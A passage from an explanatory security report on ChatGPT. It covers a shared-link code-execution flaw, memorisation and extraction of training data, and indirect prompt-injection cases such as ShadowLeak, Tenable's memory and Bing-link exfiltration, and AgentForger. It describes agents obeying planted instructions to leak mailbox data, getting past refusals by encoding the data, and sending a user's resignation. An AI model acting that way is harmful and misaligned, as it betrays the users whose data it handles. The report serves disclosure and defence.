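Parameter's attack began with a harmless graph. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that drawing a graph made ChatGPT load MathLive, a library for mathematical notation with its own on-screen keyboard. MathLive then waited in the main page for messages about this keyboard. Browsers allow frames from different websites to send each other messages, which is safe as long as the receiver checks who sent them, but MathLive did not check.

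The attacker therefore put a graph and a Preview into the same conversation. The graph loaded MathLive, and the code in the Preview sent MathLive a new keyboard layout and then a request to show the keyboard. The layout could contain HTML, the language that describes web pages, and MathLive inserted that HTML into the main ChatGPT page.

Browsers do not run scripts that a page inserts in this way, so the HTML created a new frame instead. Because the main page had made the frame, the browser gave it ChatGPT's own identity and did not sandbox it.

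The content security policy still blocked scripts written directly into the frame but allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address repeated part of the request in its reply, in a form that the browser would run. The researchers put their code in the request, and the browser ran the reply as a script from an approved source.

The code could now do anything on the site that the signed-in victim could. In the test it listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server. Goyal says it could also have read files and changed the account.

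The attack had two versions, and both required the victim to be signed in. In the most reliable version, the victim had to open the link and click the Preview button once. The researchers later marked the code so that ChatGPT opened the Preview automatically, so the victim no longer had to click the button. Parameter's statement that opening the link was enough is true only of this later version. The researchers repeated this version three times in a separate account, where their code ran about four and a half seconds after the page opened.

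Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it and raised it to the highest severity on 21 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), and fixed it on 26 October. The company paid $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) notes that removing YouTube from the approved list would not have been enough, since the Preview could still have inserted HTML into the main page. OpenAI's repair made the page reject the keyboard messages.

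Parameter used only its own test accounts and did not report any criminal use. This is reassuring about the eight days after the report, but it is weak evidence about the time before, when someone else could have found the same flaw.

Check Point had found a separate flaw in Preview, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September. Preview code could open a window outside the sandbox, which also bypassed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outgoing connections. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), an attacker could have used this to send out chat messages or display a fake update. Unlike Parameter's flaw, it did not rely on running code as chatgpt.com.

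### A stranger's medical details in a reply

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him what looked like another person's medical records. He reported this through Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI uses to receive reports of security flaws. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible". Uzonyi reported it again, and OpenAI eventually reopened the case, rated it in the most serious category and paid him $2,000.

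*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), the disclosure, is inconsistent about whether OpenAI confirmed that the data was genuine and belonged to another user. OpenAI did so according to the abstract, but not according to the chronology, which is better evidence because it follows the messages on the platform. OpenAI acknowledged an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions" and said it had fixed it. ChatGPT probably had a real fault, but it is still unknown whether Uzonyi received a patient's records.

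Realistic detail in a reply is weak evidence of a leak, because a language model can invent a patient, complete with a date of birth, a diagnosis and a file name. A leak may also have occurred even if a reviewer cannot reproduce the reply. The March 2023 fault depended on another user's request being cancelled at the wrong moment, so a reviewer who repeated a user's steps an hour later could easily have found nothing wrong.

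Uzonyi suggests two possible causes. ChatGPT may have mixed up the stored intermediate results of different users' requests, which would resemble the 2023 fault, or its file search may have looked in another user's uploads. He had no access to OpenAI's systems, so he could not test either idea.

OpenAI is in a much better position to find out whether a reply leaked a stranger's file. If it has kept the relevant logs, it can check what text was in the context window when the model wrote the reply. If the file was there, the reply leaked it. If not, the model probably invented the details or had memorised them in training. This check could not rule out a leak, though, because a mix-up in the stored intermediate results could affect the reply without leaving the stranger's text in the window. OpenAI could then search users' files for something distinctive in the reply, such as a patient number.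 A match on a long number would be very strong evidence of a leak, but a match on a common name would not.

Someone who already suspects a leak can test for it with Moore's method of planted bait. A researcher with two accounts could put a random 20-digit number in one and look for it in the other. The chance of the model producing that number by coincidence is one in a hundred billion billion, so if it appeared, it would have come from the first account. Uzonyi could not do this because he was not looking for a leak.

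He recommends that someone with access to the logs examine any report of a stranger's data before a reviewer closes it. That seems right, since the reporter cannot supply the proof that the reviewer demanded.

### What two-factor login and session review can stop

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, along with the password. Session review means checking which devices are logged in and logging out any that look unfamiliar. ChatGPT also lets users log out of all devices at once. Two-factor login and session review both protect against someone else logging in, which was the problem in only some of these cases.

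| Case | Were real people affected? | Two-factor login | Session review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching fault, March 2023 | Yes, strangers saw chat titles | No help | No help |
| Infostealers | Yes | Stops a thief who has only the password | Ends a stolen session |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Yes, an attacker took contact details | Helps against later phishing | No help |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | Yes, private chats were open to anyone; no known misuse | No help | No help |
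| Hacktron, September 2026 | Yes, researchers entered staff accounts | Unclear, as the login system was at fault | Might reveal the intruder |
| Check Point, September 2026 | No, a demonstration | No help | No help |
| Parameter, October 2026 | No, a demonstration | No help | No help |
| Bugcrowd report, 2026 | Not established | No help | No help |

Two-factor login does not stop a thief who copies a live session token, because the victim has already passed the second check. It could not stop Parameter's attack for the same reason. Reviewing sessions would not have revealed that attack either, because the code ran in the victim's own browser and no new device appeared. The code could not have read the account if the victim had opened the link in a private browser window without logging in.

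Some second factors protect against phishing better than others. A victim can type a code from a phone into a fake login page, and the criminal can use it on the real one within seconds. A passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, works only on the genuine website.

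## Personal data memorised by the model

If the training text included someone's phone number, the model may be able to reproduce it for any user, even if the number's owner has never used ChatGPT. Passkeys and session reviews protect a user's account, but they do not change what the model learned in training.

### Why training makes a model retain some texts

During training, the model predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the real token becomes more likely. It measures the error with a quantity called the loss. For a passage of n tokens, this is

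loss = −log [ p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss approaches zero as these probabilities approach 1. A model could achieve this by memorising the passage, and *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes memorisation as in a sense the optimal solution to the task.

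A model usually does better by learning general patterns than by memorising text, because it has far too few weights to store trillions of tokens and one pattern improves its predictions on many passages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model can complete with "right" or "around" after seeing many similar sentences. But no general pattern predicts the last six digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can get them right only by memorising the number.

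An unusual string is a likely candidate for memorisation, but the model also needs enough opportunities to learn it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. One page in that text listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times, and each link contained a random code that the model could not have guessed. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but failed on three that appeared between 8 and 17 times. The smallest version, less than a tenth of the size, reproduced none unless the researchers supplied part of the link.

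The same model had memorised an 87-character random string that appeared only ten times, all in one document, so 33 is not a general threshold. Larger models have more capacity to memorise such strings, and training a model repeatedly on the same text makes it more likely to retain them.

GPT-2 also predicted new text almost as well as its training text, with an average loss only about 10% lower on the training text. A model can have such a small gap and still have extremely low loss on a few memorised passages, although many researchers had taken a small gap as a sign that a model had not memorised anything.

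*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with six billion weights, could output nearly a gigabyte of its training text word for word, which would take up about a tenth of the model's capacity. OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data, and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who explains ideas without reciting the books. On the same page, it says that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data. The weights are not a folder of documents that someone could open, but the comparison with a teacher fails for passages that a model can repeat word for word.

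### Extractable and discoverable memorisation

Nasr and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring memorisation. A text is extractable if an attacker without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with the exact words that precede it in the training data.

Suppose an old forum post in the training data ends with a woman's name and mobile number. The number is discoverable if the model produces it when given the rest of the post. It is extractable if someone who has never seen the post can get the model to reveal it. Attackers can normally rely only on extraction. A developer who holds the training data can test for discoverability, which is much easier to measure.

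The researchers compared the two measures on 16,647 passages from GPT-Neo's training data. The model completed 5,010 of them when given the preceding text. Attackers' methods recovered 1,799 of these, or just over a third, even though the researchers generated several hundred billion tokens. They also recovered 618 passages that the model had not completed when given the preceding text. Discoverable memorisation is therefore a useful estimate of what is at risk, but not a strict upper limit.

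### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini's team generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2. They looked for samples that were much more predictable by GPT-2's measure than by another, such as that of a smaller model or a file-compression program, because this suggests that GPT-2 had been trained on the text. They checked 1,800 of these samples by searching the web and with OpenAI's help, and found that 604 were copies of training text.

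Forty-six of the 604 memorised samples contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. All of this was already public, but people had posted it for a particular purpose, such as letting others contact them about a software project. The model could also produce text from web pages that no longer existed. In one sample it combined fragments of unrelated pages and attributed a real murder to a man who was a victim of a different crime.

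The study counted only what the team found by hand, so its count is weak evidence of the total. But it showed that a model could leak one person's details from ordinary web text.

Three years later, Nasr's team tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. It seemed safe in normal use because only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long passages copied from the web. The team then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant and write text like the pages in its training data, which raised the rate of copying 150-fold.

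The researchers counted output as copied if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a passage in nine terabytes of web text. They chose this length after checking news articles written later than the training data, where no accidental match exceeded 25 tokens, apart from quotations. With $200 worth of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that an attacker with more money could have obtained about a gigabyte, but this assumes that ChatGPT behaves like the much smaller GPT-Neo.

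Of 15,000 outputs that the researchers checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. These outputs came from the attack, and ordinary replies would contain far less. The definition of personal information was broad, covering web addresses and social media names as well as phone numbers and birthdays. When an output appeared to contain personal information, the researchers found it in the web text 85.8% of the time. The model may have invented the rest or taken it from pages they did not have.

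The method could only confirm that the model had memorised text that was on the public web. If the model had memorised a user's private chat, the researchers would have had nothing to compare it with. The study therefore provides strong evidence about web pages but almost none about the conversations that OpenAI uses for training.

The team told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presented two attacks that undid a model's safety training and recovered thousands of training examples.

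### Newer models and fine-tuned models

Commercial models released in 2025 could still reproduce long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered large amounts of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Extraction from Claude and GPT-4.1 required bypassing their safeguards, while Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked. Claude produced four entire books almost word for word. However, famous novels appear on the web in many copies, so this result does not show that a model would reproduce a phone number that appears once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced their models from this study with stronger ones.

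It is also uncertain how often a model reproduces training text for someone who is not trying to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose entire training data they could search. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. When they used the openings of real training documents, the figure was between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates. The study did not test chat models or use real users' questions as prompts.

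Some apparent leaks are good predictions rather than memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to continue passages from Wikipedia. It produced the next ten tokens exactly for about 7.5% of passages from its training data, and for about 1.8% of comparable passages written after training had ended. The model can't have memorised the later passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent successes on short texts were good predictions. The researchers also repeated a method that another team had used to make Llama 2 produce a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method made Llama 2 produce something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's release.

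A model can also guess an email address it hasn't memorised, because many addresses follow the pattern of first name, last name and employer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models in 32 languages and got 527 correct email addresses from the largest one, in about 1% of attempts. On average, successful prompts already revealed 90% of the address, compared with 50% for failed ones. Many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts that contained a nearly identical fax number. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

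Luo and colleagues conclude that previous studies greatly overstated the leakage of personal data. That is convincing for the models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion weights, but other models do retain addresses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test of GPT-J, another open model, with 5,000 prompts that contained no names or other clues to an address. The replies included 374 different email addresses from the correspondence of the energy company Enron, which was part of the model's training data.

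An organisation can also fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing to train it on the organisation's own documents. This creates a new risk, since a hospital's letters or a bank's emails are much more sensitive than most web pages. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models could leak personal details even when these appeared only in the material a model read, and not in the answers it was learning to write. Contrary to the GPT-2 result, how often a detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether it leaked. Leakage also varied between the seven languages tested. Fine-tuning consistently increased the number of personal details that the researchers could extract from smaller models, but not from models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

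An employer would therefore have to test the finished model, since counting how often a customer's name appears in the fine-tuning data is not a reliable safety check.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a certain person's record was in its training data. Typically, the attacker measures how predictable the record is to the model and, if it is unusually predictable, concludes that the model was trained on it. If the model was fine-tuned on letters from an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was included is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

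How much an alarm proves depends on how many of the people tested are really members. Take a test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and apply it to a million people, of whom one in 1,000 is a member. There are 1,000 members, and the test flags 100 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 non-members, which is 9,990 people. Only 100 of the 10,090 alarms are correct, or about 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

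P(member | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.001) / (0.10 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0099

The alarm makes membership ten times more likely, but from a very low starting point. If the attacker already had reason to put the chance at one in two, the same alarm would raise it to 91%. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to search a population, though it can be a good way to confirm a suspicion. Nasr's team used it successfully on ChatGPT's output, where about 30% of the samples they checked by hand were copies of web text before any test was applied.

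Actual tests are often worse than the one in the example. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), most existing tests scored between 0.56 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.58 means that, given one member and one non-member, the test ranks the member higher 58% of the time. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that existing tests often mistake non-members for members.

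Stronger tests of whether a model was trained on a particular record require the attacker to train many similar models, some with the record and some without, and compare them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this for models of up to a billion weights. An outsider could not afford to do the same for a model the size of ChatGPT's.

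### Defences and their limits

OpenAI applies most of its defences before training. It removes duplicate content, which should help because repetition encourages memorisation. But Nasr and colleagues compared two 6.9-billion-weight versions of the open model Pythia, one of them trained on data without duplicates, and estimated that each had memorised 6.76 million different passages. Removing whole duplicate documents does not remove a paragraph that many different pages quote, or a link that appears 300 times on a single page.

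OpenAI (2025) also excludes websites that mainly collect personal information, and masks personal details in the remaining text with Privacy Filter, the model it uses on chats before contractors read them. A version that anyone can download detects eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, this version has difficulty with languages other than English. Carlini and colleagues had already called filtering only a first line of defence. Filtering also limits what a model can answer, because a model that never saw the names of public figures could not answer questions about them.

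After training, OpenAI teaches its models to refuse requests for private information. Refusals stop casual users, but the information can remain in the weights. To show this, Nasr's team gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had memorised, and it completed 3.5% of them exactly. A sister model with much less chat training completed 75%. An ordinary test of ChatGPT alone would therefore have suggested that it had memorised almost nothing.

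A company can also check each reply before the user sees it and block text that matches the training data or looks like personal information. A filter that looks for exact copies will miss a phone number written out in words, and one that blocks every phone number will also block a restaurant's. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes such safeguards as possible to bypass and hard to adjust to the risk for a particular user.

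Machine unlearning is meant to remove a text's influence from a model that has already learned it. The only certain method is to retrain the model without the text, which is too expensive to repeat for each person who asks for erasure. Other methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer produces the text. It is hard to prove that these methods have worked, because a model may not give a phone number in response to the test questions but still give it in response to a different one. Staufer and Morehouse add that further training can bring the information back.

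Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the trained model would be almost equally likely to come out the same if one record had been missing from the data. Formally, a training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

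Differential privacy requires training to involve chance. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, and if ε is 8, by a factor of almost 3,000. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails, and developers usually set it far below one in a million.

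Differentially private training limits the adjustment that any one record can cause and then adds random noise to the total. A phone number that appears in one record then cannot leave a clear trace, but the model still learns patterns that occur in thousands of records.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. The share of members that any test catches is at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus δ. The test in the example above caught 10% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, a ratio of ten. Since e^2.3 is about 10, no test could do that well against a model trained with ε below 2.3, ignoring the tiny δ.

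The noise also keeps the model from learning rare facts that users want, lengthens training and makes the model less accurate. The guarantee is weaker for web text, because it covers one record and a person may appear in many. If a developer protects single pages with an ε of 1, someone whose address appears on ten pages has a guarantee of only ε = 10, which allows those pages to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. Protecting people instead of pages would require knowing which pages concern the same person, which web data does not label. OpenAI's 2025 description of its safeguards does not mention differential privacy.

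### Recalled, guessed or found by search

A correct answer from ChatGPT about a private person does not by itself show that the model had memorised the information. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak (2026) reports asking several chatbots for his own phone number in May 2026. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years, along with an old address. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini would not give him his number.

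Novak thinks that ChatGPT got the details from a PDF of a records request he had sent to an American government agency in 2016. ChatGPT may have found the PDF by searching the web during the conversation, in which case the number was in the context window and the model did not need to have memorised it, or the model may have recalled the number from its training data. His account suggests a search, since he describes ChatGPT as "doing the search" when he asked for another number and it gave him that of a different Matt Novak. However, he did not repeat the test with web search turned off, so memorisation cannot be ruled out.

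Whether information is up to date is another clue to whether the model memorised it. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, cites a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. A model cannot memorise information that appears after its training ends, so an address that someone moved to after that must have come from a search or another live source. An address that has been correct for ten years could have come from the training data or a live source.

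Correct guesses can be hard to tell apart from memorised data. Staufer and Morehouse tested what GPT-4o associated with the names of 303 ordinary EU residents. The model was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of 50 characteristics, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. A name is often enough to guess someone's gender and first language. They point out that the model also predicted blue eyes correctly, although brown is the most common colour worldwide. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because blue eyes are common in parts of Europe and a model could guess them from a Scandinavian name. Sexual orientation was also among the 11 characteristics, and a model that always answered "heterosexual" would usually be right.

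The comparison that Cooper and colleagues use for text would also work for personal data. A researcher could turn off web search and ChatGPT's memory feature, then ask about a real person and many invented people with similar names. If the model gives the real person's eye colour no more confidently than the invented people's, it is guessing. If it correctly gives an unpredictable detail that was not in the prompt, such as a full phone number, it has almost certainly memorised that detail.

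A stranger could have obtained Novak's number either way, but the remedy depends on how ChatGPT got it. If ChatGPT found the PDF by searching, removing it from the web would eventually stop the leak. If the model had memorised the number, it would remain in the weights after the PDF was gone, and OpenAI would have to suppress it in replies, try to make the model unlearn it or wait until it replaced the model.

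## Hidden instructions that make ChatGPT send data out

A model can leak personal data it hasn't memorised if it can read that data while it works. Suppose the woman in Lyon links her Gmail account to ChatGPT and asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph in white text on a white background. She sees only a short advertisement, but ChatGPT also receives the hidden paragraph. If it follows the instructions there, it may look up her clinic's emails and send the contents to the stranger.

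### Why the model confuses data with instructions

OpenAI's servers turn everything in the context window into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the user's message ends and an email begins, and OpenAI trains its models to give the user's words priority over an email's. But this priority is only a learned tendency. Every token, whoever wrote it, passes through the same weights and can influence the next word.

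Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It also can't ignore every sentence in an email that looks like an instruction, because "please send the invoice by Friday" may be what the user wants to know about or wants done.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or from the company that built the app. In an indirect injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page. Indirect injections are the main threat to users' data because the user is usually the victim.

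### The three conditions for theft

An attacker can steal data with hidden instructions only if the model has access to private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

When a browser or an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's full address to the server, which usually records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can get the model to add private information to the end of an address and then read that information in the server's log. Loading an image can leak data in the same way. Even an agent that can only read web pages can therefore send data out.

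An injected instruction needs all three conditions to steal data, but it can do other damage with fewer. OpenAI demonstrated this on Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

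### ShadowLeak

In June 2025 the security company Radware found that one email could make ChatGPT leak details from a Gmail account. The attack targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for up to half an hour before it writes a report. Users could let it read their mail and browse the web in the same session.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the inbox held a genuine message with a new employee's name and address. The researchers added an email that looked like routine personnel work and contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read both, put the employee's details into a web address that led to the attacker's server, and opened it. The user did not have to click anything and saw no sign of the leak, and the employee did not need a ChatGPT account.

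The model had refused simpler versions of the request. The researchers succeeded after they persuaded it to encode the details first, claiming this was for security, so the software that opened the address received only a string that looked meaningless.

The agent could read the mailbox, where any stranger could put text, and could open any address, so it met all three conditions. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer could not have noticed it by monitoring its own network. Radware expected the same method to work through shared files, calendar invitations and other linked accounts.

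Radware reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version of its attack. OpenAI tested the email that Radware published and found that it worked 50% of the time, according to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Radware describes that email as one of several variants, so the two companies may not have tested the same text. Even at a 50% success rate, an attacker could send another email if the first one failed. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

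### Tenable's findings and the memory feature

OpenAI had already tried to separate private data from untrusted content when ChatGPT opened ordinary web pages. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) reports that ChatGPT passed the page to a second model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories or conversation. An instruction planted in the page could therefore mislead SearchGPT but not make it reveal that data.

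Tenable's researchers got around this by putting instructions in the comments under a blog post and asking ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed the instructions and ended its summary with a new instruction addressed to ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed the new instruction when the user sent the next message. A display fault on the ChatGPT website hid that instruction from the user.

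The researchers also needed a way to send the data out, because OpenAI checked links and images before showing them. The check always approved addresses on bing.com, including Bing's tracking links, which forward the reader to another site. These links are fixed, so Tenable could not add stolen text to them. Instead, it made a page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by loading the Bing links to these pages one after another.

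In another test, the user only had to ask a question. Tenable set up a website on an obscure topic, and the site gave the planted text only to OpenAI's browsing software. ChatGPT found the site through a web search.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how an attacker could write a question into a link to ChatGPT, which submitted the question as soon as the page opened. Tenable reported this on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that the fix had reached every user, but Tenable found on 6 May that the attack still worked. On 11 July OpenAI announced further protection, including a check on which site the visitor had come from.

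These attacks would normally end with the conversation, but Tenable also used SearchGPT's output to make ChatGPT save a memory that caused later replies to leak data, even in new conversations. In October 2025 the security company LayerX found that a flaw in Atlas also let attackers plant instructions in the memory. The Hacker News reported that a hostile website could do this through the victim's logged-in browser, and that the instructions then persisted across the user's devices. Deleting a conversation does not delete saved memories, so the user would have to find and remove the false one.

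OpenAI fixed some of the seven weaknesses that Tenable reported in November. Tenable did most of its research on the older GPT-4o but confirmed that several of the attacks also worked on GPT-5.

### AgentForger

Companies can use ChatGPT to build "workspace agents", which work in linked accounts such as Outlook and Slack and can run on a schedule. An employee describes the agent in a chat, and an assistant called the Builder sets it up. In 2026 Zenity Labs found that a link could supply the description instead of the employee.

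The victim had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have linked at least one account. When the victim clicked the link, the Builder submitted the attacker's text as though the victim had typed it. In the demonstration, the Builder created an agent, connected it to accounts the victim had already authorised, turned off approval for outgoing mail and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. The agent then checked the inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results.

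The agent could read private data in the user's linked accounts, the link and later emails supplied the attacker's text, and the agent could send the data out by email. Unlike in ShadowLeak, the first instructions arrived through the user's own input box, so even a model that always ranked the user above web pages and emails would have obeyed them. The website was at fault for treating text from a link as the user's command. The approval setting was weak protection because the same text could turn it off.

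Zenity Labs reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, the fix removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, and there was no sign of abuse.

### An ordinary fault in the Atlas browser

Some attacks on AI products don't involve misleading the model. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi describe one they found while at Hacktron, the company whose researchers later entered OpenAI staff accounts.

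Browsers normally reserve certain powerful controls for their own internal pages. Atlas gave some of them to every page on chatgpt.com and openai.com so that ChatGPT could open tabs and move between them. So the researchers needed a fault on only one of those pages, and found one on OpenAI's forum. The forum page accepted messages from other windows without checking who had sent them, the same mistake that made the shared-link flaw of October 2026 possible. A hostile website could use this fault to run code on the forum page and, through that page, control the browser.

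The code could continuously list the addresses of all open tabs. When someone logs in to one website with an account from another, a temporary login code often passes through the address bar, so the attacker could copy it. The researchers demonstrated this by entering a victim's private GitHub repositories. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas version 1.2025.288.15 and paid the researchers $5,000.

The three conditions don't explain this attack, because the model never processed the attacker's text. Engineers can fix such a fault completely by checking the sender of each message and giving fewer pages access to the controls. They can't check a language model in the same way, because it may follow an instruction in one wording but not in another.

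### How often the attacks succeed

Reported success rates range from a fraction of 1% to well over half, mainly because researchers count different things. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user did not give the attack away. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely do, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the average also includes beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker could do better than that.

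Two other studies used prepared attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes simulated legal work, in which planted text might redirect a confidential email to the wrong person. *INFUSE* (2026) measured attacks on agents without added defences, with 1,599 runs against GPT-5. Neither tested ChatGPT itself, which includes OpenAI's protections around the model.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported the results for GPT-5.6. Gray Swan, a security company working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. VentureBeat reported results for Anthropic's Claude from up to 200 attack attempts on an agent that used a graphical interface.

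| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, including the GPT-5 family | Each attempt | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| DTap, May 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Each attack in simulated legal work | 66.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | Same | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 9.5% |
| INFUSE, October 2026 | GPT-5 | Each attack run | 26.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | Same | 12.6% |
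| GPT-Red, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Each indirect attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-Red, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Each indirect attempt | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Same | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| | Same | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |

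Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, 8.5% for a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra had the same rate in the Gray Swan test, but for 15 attempts. Astra is therefore much harder to attack, although the two tests used different sets of attacks. A risk assessment would need to consider how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts.

OpenAI's 0.21% is probably too optimistic as a guide to real attacks, because OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red. The Gray Swan result is better evidence because people wrote those attacks. But the attacks were a fixed set, and a determined attacker would adapt them to Astra, which can make a large difference. In a copy of the competition's scenarios, human attackers got through GPT-5.1's defences in 13%, while GPT-Red, which kept revising its attacks, got through in 84%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

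A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack. In *INFUSE*, only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Nano, a small model, but it also completed only 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. *DTap* found that OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 partly because it overlooked the planted text.

Newer models aren't always safer. On OpenAI's test of known attacks through linked accounts, the success rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, according to figures VentureBeat took from the company's reports. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did better on later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models that followed in November, and Astra's results may not apply to them.

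### What the defences prevent and what they cost

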